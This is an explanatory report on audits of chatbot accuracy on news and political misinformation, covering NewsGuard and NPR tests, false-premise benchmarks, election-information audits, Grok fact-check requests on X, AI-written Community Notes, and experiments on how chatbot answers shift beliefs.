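The choice of questions may explain why web pages helped so little. The researchers chose subjects on which online sources conflict or invite confusion. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity, after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela higher. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who had already seen the chatbot's answer treated a single matching page as enough. Searches on well-documented subjects might have helped more, and people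 willing to install tracking software may not be typical. But in a data void, someone who searches for confirmation that the mayor sold the ambulance may find the Courier again.

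## How often chatbots repeat false claims

Failure rates in audits of chatbots on news and politics range from about 1% to 90%. Chatbots differ in quality, but much of the range comes from the auditors' choices of questions, wording and grading rules. These choices help explain why NewsGuard found false Pravda stories in a third of answers, while Alyukov and colleagues found false claims in only 5%.

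### NewsGuard's regular test

NewsGuard has run a broader version of its Pravda test since 2024. Each round uses about ten false claims that are spreading online, drawn from the company's catalogue of provable falsehoods (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). As in the Pravda test, analysts use a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt for each claim. For the ambulance rumour, the neutral prompt might be "Did the mayor of Port Ellery sell the ambulance?", the leading prompt "Why did the mayor sell the ambulance?", and the malicious prompt a request for a news story about the sale.

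NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search. Chatbots that once refused a sensitive question, or said it concerned events after their training cutoff, now answer from whatever the search finds, including propaganda.

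The headline leaves out an improvement. If an answer that neither repeated the claim nor declined the question counts as a debunk, the figures work out as follows:

| Outcome | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

In 2025, a person asking a chatbot about one of these claims was more likely than a year earlier to get a falsehood, but also more likely to get a correction, because chatbots refused to answer less often. Whether this is a change for the worse depends on how many people who are refused an answer find a better source, and how many go on believing the claim.

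The claims also change from round to round, so a harder set can raise the rate even if the chatbots stay the same. Scores for individual chatbots, which NewsGuard first published in September 2025, are even less reliable because each is based on only 30 answers (ten claims with three prompts each). In the August 2025 round, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 16.67%, according to The Decoder. Those scores correspond to three and five answers. Perplexity's decline is harder to attribute to chance, since it debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of those tested a year later.

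In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covered eleven chatbots and ten claims. The fall from 35% is only weak evidence of progress, because the January test used different claims and one more chatbot. NewsGuard tested the same eleven chatbots again in May, but its public announcement of the results gives no overall rate.

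These rates are for difficult cases, because NewsGuard picks claims on controversial subjects and a third of the prompts ask for misinformation outright. One of the August 2025 claims, which few people outside Moldova would ever ask about, was that the leader of the country's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. It came from a Russian influence operation known as Storm-1516.

The company has also changed its grading rules over time. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, but it counts a refusal as a failure. Under that rule, the rate for August 2024 would have been 49% instead of 18%.

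### Chatbots compared with search engines

In an experiment published in August 2026, NPR, working with NewsGuard, compared chatbots with ordinary search by putting the same questions to six chatbots and four search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a question with a false premise, but did not ask for misinformation outright.

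One false narrative, spread by outlets aligned with the Kremlin, was that Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia shelled in June. When asked the leading question of why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. Across all 30 questions, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it met three conditions: it opened by giving the correct response or challenging the premise, it accurately analysed the premise or its sources at some point, and it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met one or two conditions was "muddled", and one that met none was a complete failure. The quarter of answers that did not debunk a narrative includes the muddled ones.

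Meta AI, for example, accepted a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there. It credited the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. Pro-Russian websites had circulated a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI's answer included a caveat that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR that a caveat is better than none, but doubted that one so far down makes up for the rest of the answer.

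To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false narrative in any way. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the narrative uncritically. One accurate link was enough for a pass, even if most people would never have clicked it. This rule favored search engines, but the chatbots still failed less often.

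AI summaries failed to debunk false narratives more often than ordinary search results did, though this varied a good deal by search engine. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives. Bing's appeared for under half of the queries, and when they did appear, they usually failed to debunk the narrative. DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The first objection has some merit for mixed answers such as Meta AI's, but NPR found that AI summaries seldom gave them. Google is probably right that few people ask these questions, so the test cannot measure the risk in everyday use. The comparison between products is still valid because they all received the same questions.

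The companies' reactions also make the test hard to repeat. Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft, and Google said some of its responses had already changed. Asking the same 30 questions again would therefore probably overstate how much the products had improved overall.

The experiment also tested only the first answer. Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy researcher, told NPR that chatbots usually do better when a user tells them to look at the evidence and sources again. People who routinely do this may see fewer errors than the test found.

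### False premises and leading questions

The best chatbots make few mistakes on ordinary news questions. Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 each answered at least 95% correctly, Gemini 3 Pro about 94%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 90%, GPT-5 85%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini 69%.

Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% in the other five languages. The models could read and write Hindi well enough, but their searches often missed the right page, which was the cause of most errors in this test. For Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Some of the gap arose because BBC Hindi carries more local news, which chatbots handle badly in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from servers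 in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

Suzgun and colleagues then tested questions with false premises. They based the questions on news stories from the United States and Canada and changed one detail in each. For example, the BBC had reported that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked what percentage the Heritage Foundation had given. The options included 53%, and a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", let the model reject the premise.

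On the unaltered questions, the four models in this test scored 88–96%. Their scores on 100 altered questions each were much lower:

| Model | Answered correctly | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Random guessing would score about 17%, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance. It accepted the false premise in 64% of cases. Claude's low score is less alarming, because it often identified the error but still chose a wrong option. In an ordinary conversation, it might have told the user about the error. Grok often chose the right answer without mentioning the error, because its search had found the correct facts.

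The altered details were deliberately subtle, and the questions covered only four days of news in English. The alterations are more like the mistakes of someone who half remembers a story than like a planted rumour. Still, the results show that a chatbot's high score on well-formed questions is weak evidence of how it will handle questions containing false details.

Chatbots handle false premises much better when journalists have already debunked them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers wrote 50 leading questions about election controversies in ten US states, such as voting by noncitizens and tampering with voter rolls. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of answers in English and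 89% in Spanish. They endorsed it in 1% and 2%, respectively, and hedged in most of the rest.

The models did best on specific allegations of past fraud, which fact-checkers had covered at length. They did worse on vaguer concerns, such as the security of voting machines. Five of the six failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues describe their results as a best case and warn that they may not apply to new or very local claims. The results may therefore not apply to a leading question about the Port Ellery ambulance, which would involve a claim that is both new and very local.

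Chatbots may repeat a false claim even after a correction has been published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars. It asked before and after publishing its own fact-checks, and several models gave misinformation both times. Full Fact tested claims it had decided were worth checking, so the results show that errors can persist after a correction, but not how often they do.

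Telling a chatbot what one believes might also affect the answer. The researchers behind *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* took 100 claims from fact-checking articles on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local affairs. They put each to four assistants, sometimes in the role of a fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim and sometimes in the role of a believer who wanted it confirmed. The table gives the share of cited sources that had low credibility ratings, leaving out sources that nobody had rated:

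| Assistant | Asked by a fact-checker | Asked by a believer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Perplexity | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.0% | 1.1% |

All four differences are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5's reasoning mode made a larger difference. When the model worked through a problem before answering, 0.4% of its rated sources had low credibility, compared with 2.2% when it did not.

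These percentages are small partly because the researchers counted sources instead of answers. GPT-4o cited an average of 14 sources per conversation, so a disinformation site usually appeared among many reliable ones. GPT-4o cited at least one disinformation site in 14% of its conversations, and GPT-5 did so in 15%. The researchers also graded the sources and how well they supported the answers, which is different from counting answers that endorsed a false claim.

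Maristany de las Casas counted answers and found that wording had a clearer effect. However, the most slanted prompts in that study demanded evidence, which is more forceful than mentioning a belief.

### What counts as a failure

The same answers can produce very different failure rates, depending on what graders count as a failure. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits of chatbots' answers to ordinary news questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They counted both factual errors and missing or misleading attribution as significant issues.

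Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbots' answers, used a still broader standard: an answer could fail on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. It put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Two other audits covered the rules for voting in the 2026 US midterm elections. De la Fuente and colleagues asked their six models 150 practical questions, such as how to register or vote by mail. In October, the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported the results, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them.

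Each of these audits supports at least two failure rates:

| Audit | Broader count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, election questions | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% contained a factual error |
| EBU and BBC, news questions | 45% had a significant issue of any kind | 20% had a major accuracy problem |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, voting rules in English | 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong | 12% were outdated or wrong |
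| de la Fuente and colleagues, leading questions in English | 9% did not refute the claim | 1% endorsed it |
| Dewey Square Group, voting rules | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% could mislead a voter |

Writers often quote the share of answers with any kind of failure as if it were the share containing false claims. For example, Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article by one of Forum AI's experts, states that "The tools are wrong 90% of the time". Just over a third of the election answers contained a factual error. The other failed answers had problems such as a partisan slant or a link to a foreign state-controlled outlet, which can also mislead readers but are not false claims.

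In the EBU study, 76% of Gemini's answers had significant issues, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. The main reason was poor sourcing, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. Results had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC round published in February 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, although the companies had released newer models by then.

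The two audits of voting rules used different questions and chatbots and ran in different months, but both found that roughly one answer in eight was outdated or wrong. Many of these errors came from information that had once been correct. Five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave Arizona's deadline for voters to fix a signature problem as five business days after the election. A temporary law covering 2026 sets it at five calendar days. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late.

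Accuracy varied widely between chatbots. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, and Muse Spark to 61%. The average for all six chatbots was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, mainly because the Spanish answers left out exceptions or deadlines. The researchers deliberately chose states with recent changes or disputes, so the national average would probably be higher. In the Dewey Square test, Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors, though Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of NPR's report.

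Refusals also complicated the count when the *Washington Post* examined 3,000 voter guides that chatbots had written. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an address 48% of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. Wrong districts therefore made up about 11% of all attempts, which is still serious for a voter who relies on the guide. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but that figure is how often the chatbots failed to find a district.

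Some audits count how often chatbots cite dubious sources without checking whether the answers are true. NewsGuard tested how often seven chatbots cite "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers, much as the Port Ellery Courier does. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of 168 answers about the midterms, ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two NewsGuard analysts, who described the results in *Politico* magazine.

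NewsGuard based the questions on subjects that 12 of these sites had recently covered, so the sites were unusually likely to turn up, and the rate for all questions about the midterms must be lower. A partisan site can also report a fact correctly, and in most of the answers the chatbot also cited other sources in the text. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, which the analysts think may reflect the left-leaning sites publishing more. The audit's most useful finding is the lack of a label identifying these sites as partisan, because a reader who sees only a link to what looks like a local newspaper has no reason to be suspicious.

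### From an audit to everyday use

An audit that selects false stories measures how often a chatbot fails when somebody asks about one. To estimate how often a chatbot repeats such stories across all its answers, one also needs to know how often people ask about them:

Rate across all questions = share of questions about such stories × failure rate on those questions

Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions, and 2,000 of them concern a false story of the kind that auditors choose. If the chatbot repeats the story in 25% of those cases, it does so 500 times, or in 0.05% of all its answers.

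The chatbot will also make ordinary mistakes. If it gets 5% of the other 998,000 questions wrong, close to the error rate of the best systems in the multiple-choice test by Suzgun and colleagues, that adds 49,900 wrong answers, and the 500 repeated stories make up about 1% of all its errors. The same chatbot can therefore fail 25% of the questions in an audit, repeat planted or viral falsehoods in 0.05% of its answers, and get about 5% of all questions wrong.

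The 0.2% in this example is invented, because researchers outside the companies do not have the records they would need to measure it. The result depends heavily on this figure. If 2% of questions concerned such stories, the chatbot would repeat them 5,000 times per million questions, compared with 50 times if the figure were 0.02%.

A low average can also hide a local problem, because people tend to ask about a rumour while it is spreading. In the week after the Courier publishes its story, half of all questions about Port Ellery's mayor might concern the ambulance. At a 25% failure rate, one in eight answers about the mayor would repeat the rumour. The rate could be higher than 25% in the first few days, before the county newspaper prints its denial.

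## People who ask chatbots to check a claim

Chatbot companies normally keep users' questions private, but some are visible on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Its built-in chatbot, Grok, replies in public when a user tags it under a post. Someone who sees the Courier's ambulance story there can write "@grok is this true?" underneath and will usually get an answer within minutes. Unlike the leading questions that auditors use, this one doesn't assume that the story is true.

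### Who asks, and about what

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected the English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that answer on X when tagged. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports almost 1.4 million of these requests between March and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. "Is this true?" was the most common message of any kind to Grok, with 447,083 posts. Other versions of the paper, which also cover February, give totals between 1.5 and 1.7 million.

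Most requests concerned politics, economics and current events. Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to a summary by Rand. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated those posts inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. Users chose which posts to question, so the ratings don't measure how accurate each party's posts are in general. They do suggest that Grok's ratings did not simply favor the party whose supporters use it most.

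Only a minority of requests to Grok on X are for fact-checking. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used a language model to sort requests by purpose, drawing on a sample of 169,137 requests and replies from Grok's first twelve weeks on X. General questions made up 36.6% of requests, verification 17.8%, debate 12.5% and humour 9.9%. The verification share is more than twice the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues found, but the two studies used different methods and covered different periods, and just over half of the requests in *Asking Grok* were not in English. About 80% of requests were replies within an existing conversation, so people mostly asked Grok about something they had just read.

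Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once. The true share is probably lower. Renault and colleagues' figures imply roughly 20 million interactions with the two bots in 2025, so the Bobek sample can include only a small part of them, and many people who appear in it once probably asked at other times too.

People ask Grok to check true posts about as often as false ones, judging by Grok's own verdicts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 47,899 requests, a one-in-ten sample from January and February 2026. Grok called 19,042 of the questioned posts true or false, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". It gave mixed verdicts on a fifth of the posts it answered about. The researchers also had a Perplexity model judge some of the same posts. When it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This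 is somewhat reassuring, although two models that search the same web can make the same mistake.

Some people tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post rather than because they doubt a claim. A language model classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Excluding these raised the share of "true" verdicts only slightly, to 53.2%.

Most replies gave the user little to check. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

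The requests can be useful even when the replies are wrong. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) introduced Indicator's public tracker of the posts that attract the most English-language requests for fact-checks. It shows how many people asked about each post, a typical reply from Grok, and any corrections that other users proposed. Mantzarlis treats a burst of requests as a sign that a post may contain either viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok answers. Grok judged many questioned posts true, so a burst alone is not enough to identify misinformation. The tracker also shows that Grok still relies on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which X's owner, Elon Musk, has disparaged.

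### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

To judge the quality of the replies, Renault and colleagues compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with ratings by human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so that figure is a more useful benchmark for the bots than 100%. When a post mixes accurate and inaccurate statements, or uses a correct figure misleadingly, two careful fact-checkers may reach different verdicts, and a bot cannot agree with both.

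A bot can agree with human fact-checkers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that only two verdicts are possible, and that each fact-checker judges 90% of posts correctly and makes errors independently of the others. Two fact-checkers will then both be right on 81% of posts and both be wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A bot that was always right would agree with each of them on 90%. A bot that agrees with fact-checkers less often than they agree with each other, as both bots did here, is probably less reliable than another fact-checker would be.

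The shortfall may be smaller than it first appeared. Wack and Warren describe a revised version of the paper that uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. In that version, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The earlier version also tested models through the API, which developers use to build Grok into their own software. According to Rand, Grok 4 reached 64% that way, the same as the humans. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

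The two bots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true while the other called it false. So the answer a person received depended partly on which bot they tagged, and Republicans and Democrats tend to tag different ones.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States to see whether such fact-checks change what people believe. Participants' beliefs moved towards the verdicts they read, so a wrong verdict could presumably mislead people too. The effect on belief accuracy, meaning how far a person believes true claims and disbelieves false ones, was about as large as in earlier studies of professional fact-checking. The experiment did not compare chatbots with professionals directly.

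Republican and Democratic participants responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but naming Perplexity caused no such split. Grok's name is always visible on X, so the results with the name shown are the better guide to what happens there. Besides the person who chose to consult Grok by tagging it, other people read the reply, and some of them may distrust it from the start.

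### Breaking news and fake images

In the first hours of an event, a chatbot's search may find little reliable information, a gap known as a data void. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test that used mostly older claims and warns that chatbots could do worse on breaking news.

The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 was an early example of people asking a chatbot to check claims. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* draws on about 450,000 posts that Grok published in four days. Nearly 130,000 concerned the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation or with verifying what people had seen.

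An AI-generated video with more than 6.8 million views appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before other users attached a correction to the post, 31% of the replies said that the video showed real damage at the airport. Some replies sent within the same minute contradicted each other. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited text that did not appear in the video.

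A chatbot generates each reply anew, so a single test can be misleading. If every reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, a person who asked three times would have a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation.

A news search can confirm that an event happened without confirming that a particular image or video shows it. Another AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after a supposed Iranian strike. Grok repeatedly judged it real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. A link to one of these reports would have looked like good evidence, because they were accurate and Iran had struck Israel, but they contained no information about where the video came from.

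Grok was more consistent about a written claim from the same week. A widely seen post alleged that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok said it could not verify this. The claim had no picture for Grok to misread, but one example cannot establish that text is easier for Grok to check than video.

Grok's answers about the airport improved once the correction appeared beneath the video. Grok began citing the correction within about a minute and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though it still sometimes called the footage real.

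Grok showed a similar dependence on human checkers during a larger war with Iran, which began with American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examines Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok posted three such replies on the day before the war, 147 on its first day and 214 on its second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, it had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages.

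Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed 160 children and five staff. Several posts falsely claimed that genuine footage of the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to Minab, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings.

ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its figures do not measure how often Grok was right about the war. The group acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. Full Fact found that published corrections do not always help. Mantzarlis advises against relying on Grok for fast-moving stories, citing false replies about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran.

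### When other people can read the reply

An answer in a private chat normally reaches one person, while anyone on X can read Grok's reply, argue with it or share a screenshot of it. But most replies attract little attention. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies.

A reply with few views can still serve as evidence in an argument. The person who posted the fake airport video insisted it was real and challenged doubters to ask Grok. When that person tagged Grok, it contradicted the claim, but the post had so many conflicting replies that people on either side could find one to quote.

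*X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes how a false correction written by AI spread. In October 2025, the broadcaster MSNBC posted a video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI program drafted a correction that wrongly said the new footage was from 2017. X never approved the draft, and only some users could see it, but screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the claim and later deleted the post. The program later generated a statement that the draft was wrong, but by then the screenshots were circulating without it.

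Errors that a chatbot makes in public are at least easier for others to catch. Mantzarlis notes that even X's head of product has publicly corrected Grok, which could not happen in a private conversation unless the user shared it. Researchers can also count mistakes on X without relying on a company's internal records.

Convenience may still discourage people from looking further. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school. He teaches people to leave a doubtful post and look for reliable sources elsewhere, and he sees Grok users doing the opposite. Most of Grok's replies name no source, so users often have no obvious place to look next.

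### Whether Grok displaced Community Notes

X already had a system for correcting posts called Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes with sources and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if people who have usually disagreed in the past both find it helpful. This guards against one political side controlling the corrections, but the process is slow. Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk* reports that roughly 90% of notes never appear publicly.

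Grok answers much faster and far more often than Community Notes. In the data from early 2026, it took a median of 59 seconds to reply. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked about ever displayed a note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no displayed correction for 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterms.

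Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, which Community Notes cannot do in public. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts were accurate, but X's rules kept all of them from being shown. If the Port Ellery council had really sold its ambulance and residents doubted the news, a volunteer could write a note confirming the sale, but readers would never see it under the post.

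Some people may have stopped using Community Notes once they could ask Grok. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's introduction to project how the programme would have developed without it. In the three months afterwards, the programme had fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than projected.

Such a comparison cannot separate Grok's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Three months is also a short period for projecting a trend, especially since Indicator describes the programme as already in gentle decline. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in proposed notes and suggest that chatbots may be replacing the programme, but they say their data do not show that Grok caused the fall.

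Evidence from individual posts offers little support for the idea that Grok displaces Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often people tagged Grok under a post and whether the post later received a helpful note. The two systems also mostly dealt with different posts, since only 4.9% of the posts in the sample received any note. Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok complements Community Notes rather than replacing it. This does not refute Zhou and Hou, because volunteers could lose interest in the whole programme without it showing up in comparisons between posts.

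### Notes written by a language model

Since September 2025, X has also let AI programs write Community Notes, though human volunteers still decide which ones appear. Indicator found that the AI writers' share of notes rated helpful rose from an average of 11% in December to about 18% in early January. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that by October 2026, six AI writers run by X dominated the programme. X therefore runs both Grok and much of the system that might correct Grok's errors.

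*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a test of the researchers' own AI note writer on the live platform. From November 2025 to January 2026, the AI searched the web and X for evidence about posts that users had flagged, decided whether a note was justified, and published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Each note was labelled as written by AI. The researchers compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers.

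| Measure | Model's notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Displayed publicly | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rejected as unhelpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The model's lower display rate is misleading. X lets AI programs write about a post only after enough users have flagged it, so human notes often came first and collected more ratings. The scoring formula keeps a note's score close to zero until it has enough ratings, which puts later notes at a disadvantage. The last row removes much of this problem by counting only people who rated all the notes on a post, and in that comparison the model's notes did slightly better.

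Individual raters also found the model's notes more helpful than human notes, but most of this advantage came from the political centre and left. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), the estimated advantage was 0.098 among politically neutral raters, 0.095 among left-leaning raters and only about 0.012 among right-leaning raters.

Corrections that need fewer ratings could leave volunteers with more time for other notes. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank, estimates that volunteers give 304 ratings for each successful AI-written note, compared with 908 for each successful human-written one.

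Volunteers rate whether they find a note helpful, not whether it is true. The raters in Li and Bakker's test tended to describe the model's notes as more neutral and better sourced, but a false note could have both qualities. The model's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage over human writers on posts about AI-generated content.

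## What chatbot answers do to beliefs

In most experiments, people's beliefs move towards what a chatbot tells them, as Renault and colleagues found with fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity. The effect therefore depends on whether the chatbot answers questions freely, gives a right verdict on a claim, gives a wrong or uncertain one, or follows an instruction to mislead. It also depends on what people would have done without a chatbot, which for many is to search the web.

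### Web search as the baseline

Searching online can make people more likely to believe a false story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in the United States with popular news articles, which professional fact-checkers rated for accuracy. In the first, participants judged articles within 48 hours of publication. Encouraging them to search online made them 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, an increase of 5.7 percentage points. The increase was 18–22% in the next three experiments, which included searches three to six months after publication and articles about COVID-19.

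In the second experiment, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched to calling it false.

Data voids are the likely cause of this increase in belief. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded participants' Google results, and belief rose mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. This is a correlation, since people chose their own search terms. Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality sites, so it did not simply make people worse at judging news. All five experiments took place before Google began placing AI Overviews above its results, and they measured beliefs straight after the search.

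### Answering questions freely

Chatbots informed people about as well as search engines did in trials by the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The trials involved 2,858 people in the UK. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the claims again.

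Whether they used a chatbot or search, participants came to believe true claims more and false claims less on the topics they researched than on the topics they didn't. Research widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.26 in the units of the researchers' statistical model, and chatbots widened it by only 0.02 more than search did. People with a chatbot finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for people using search.

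The estimated difference of 0.02 is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues treat the result as a sign of equivalence because the interval contains every difference they had defined as negligible, but it also contains larger differences.

In a second study with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed beliefs in true and false claims differently from standard GPT-4o.

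Search improved beliefs in these trials but worsened them in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, probably because subjects like climate change are well covered, while new false stories often fall into a data void. The chatbots were also asked about well-covered subjects, and they answered without searching the web, so newly planted pages could not affect their answers. A trial of chatbots that search the web, using new rumours like the one about the Port Ellery ambulance, might have different results. The AI Security Institute concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated", but adds that models are becoming more persuasive.

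### Right, wrong and uncertain verdicts

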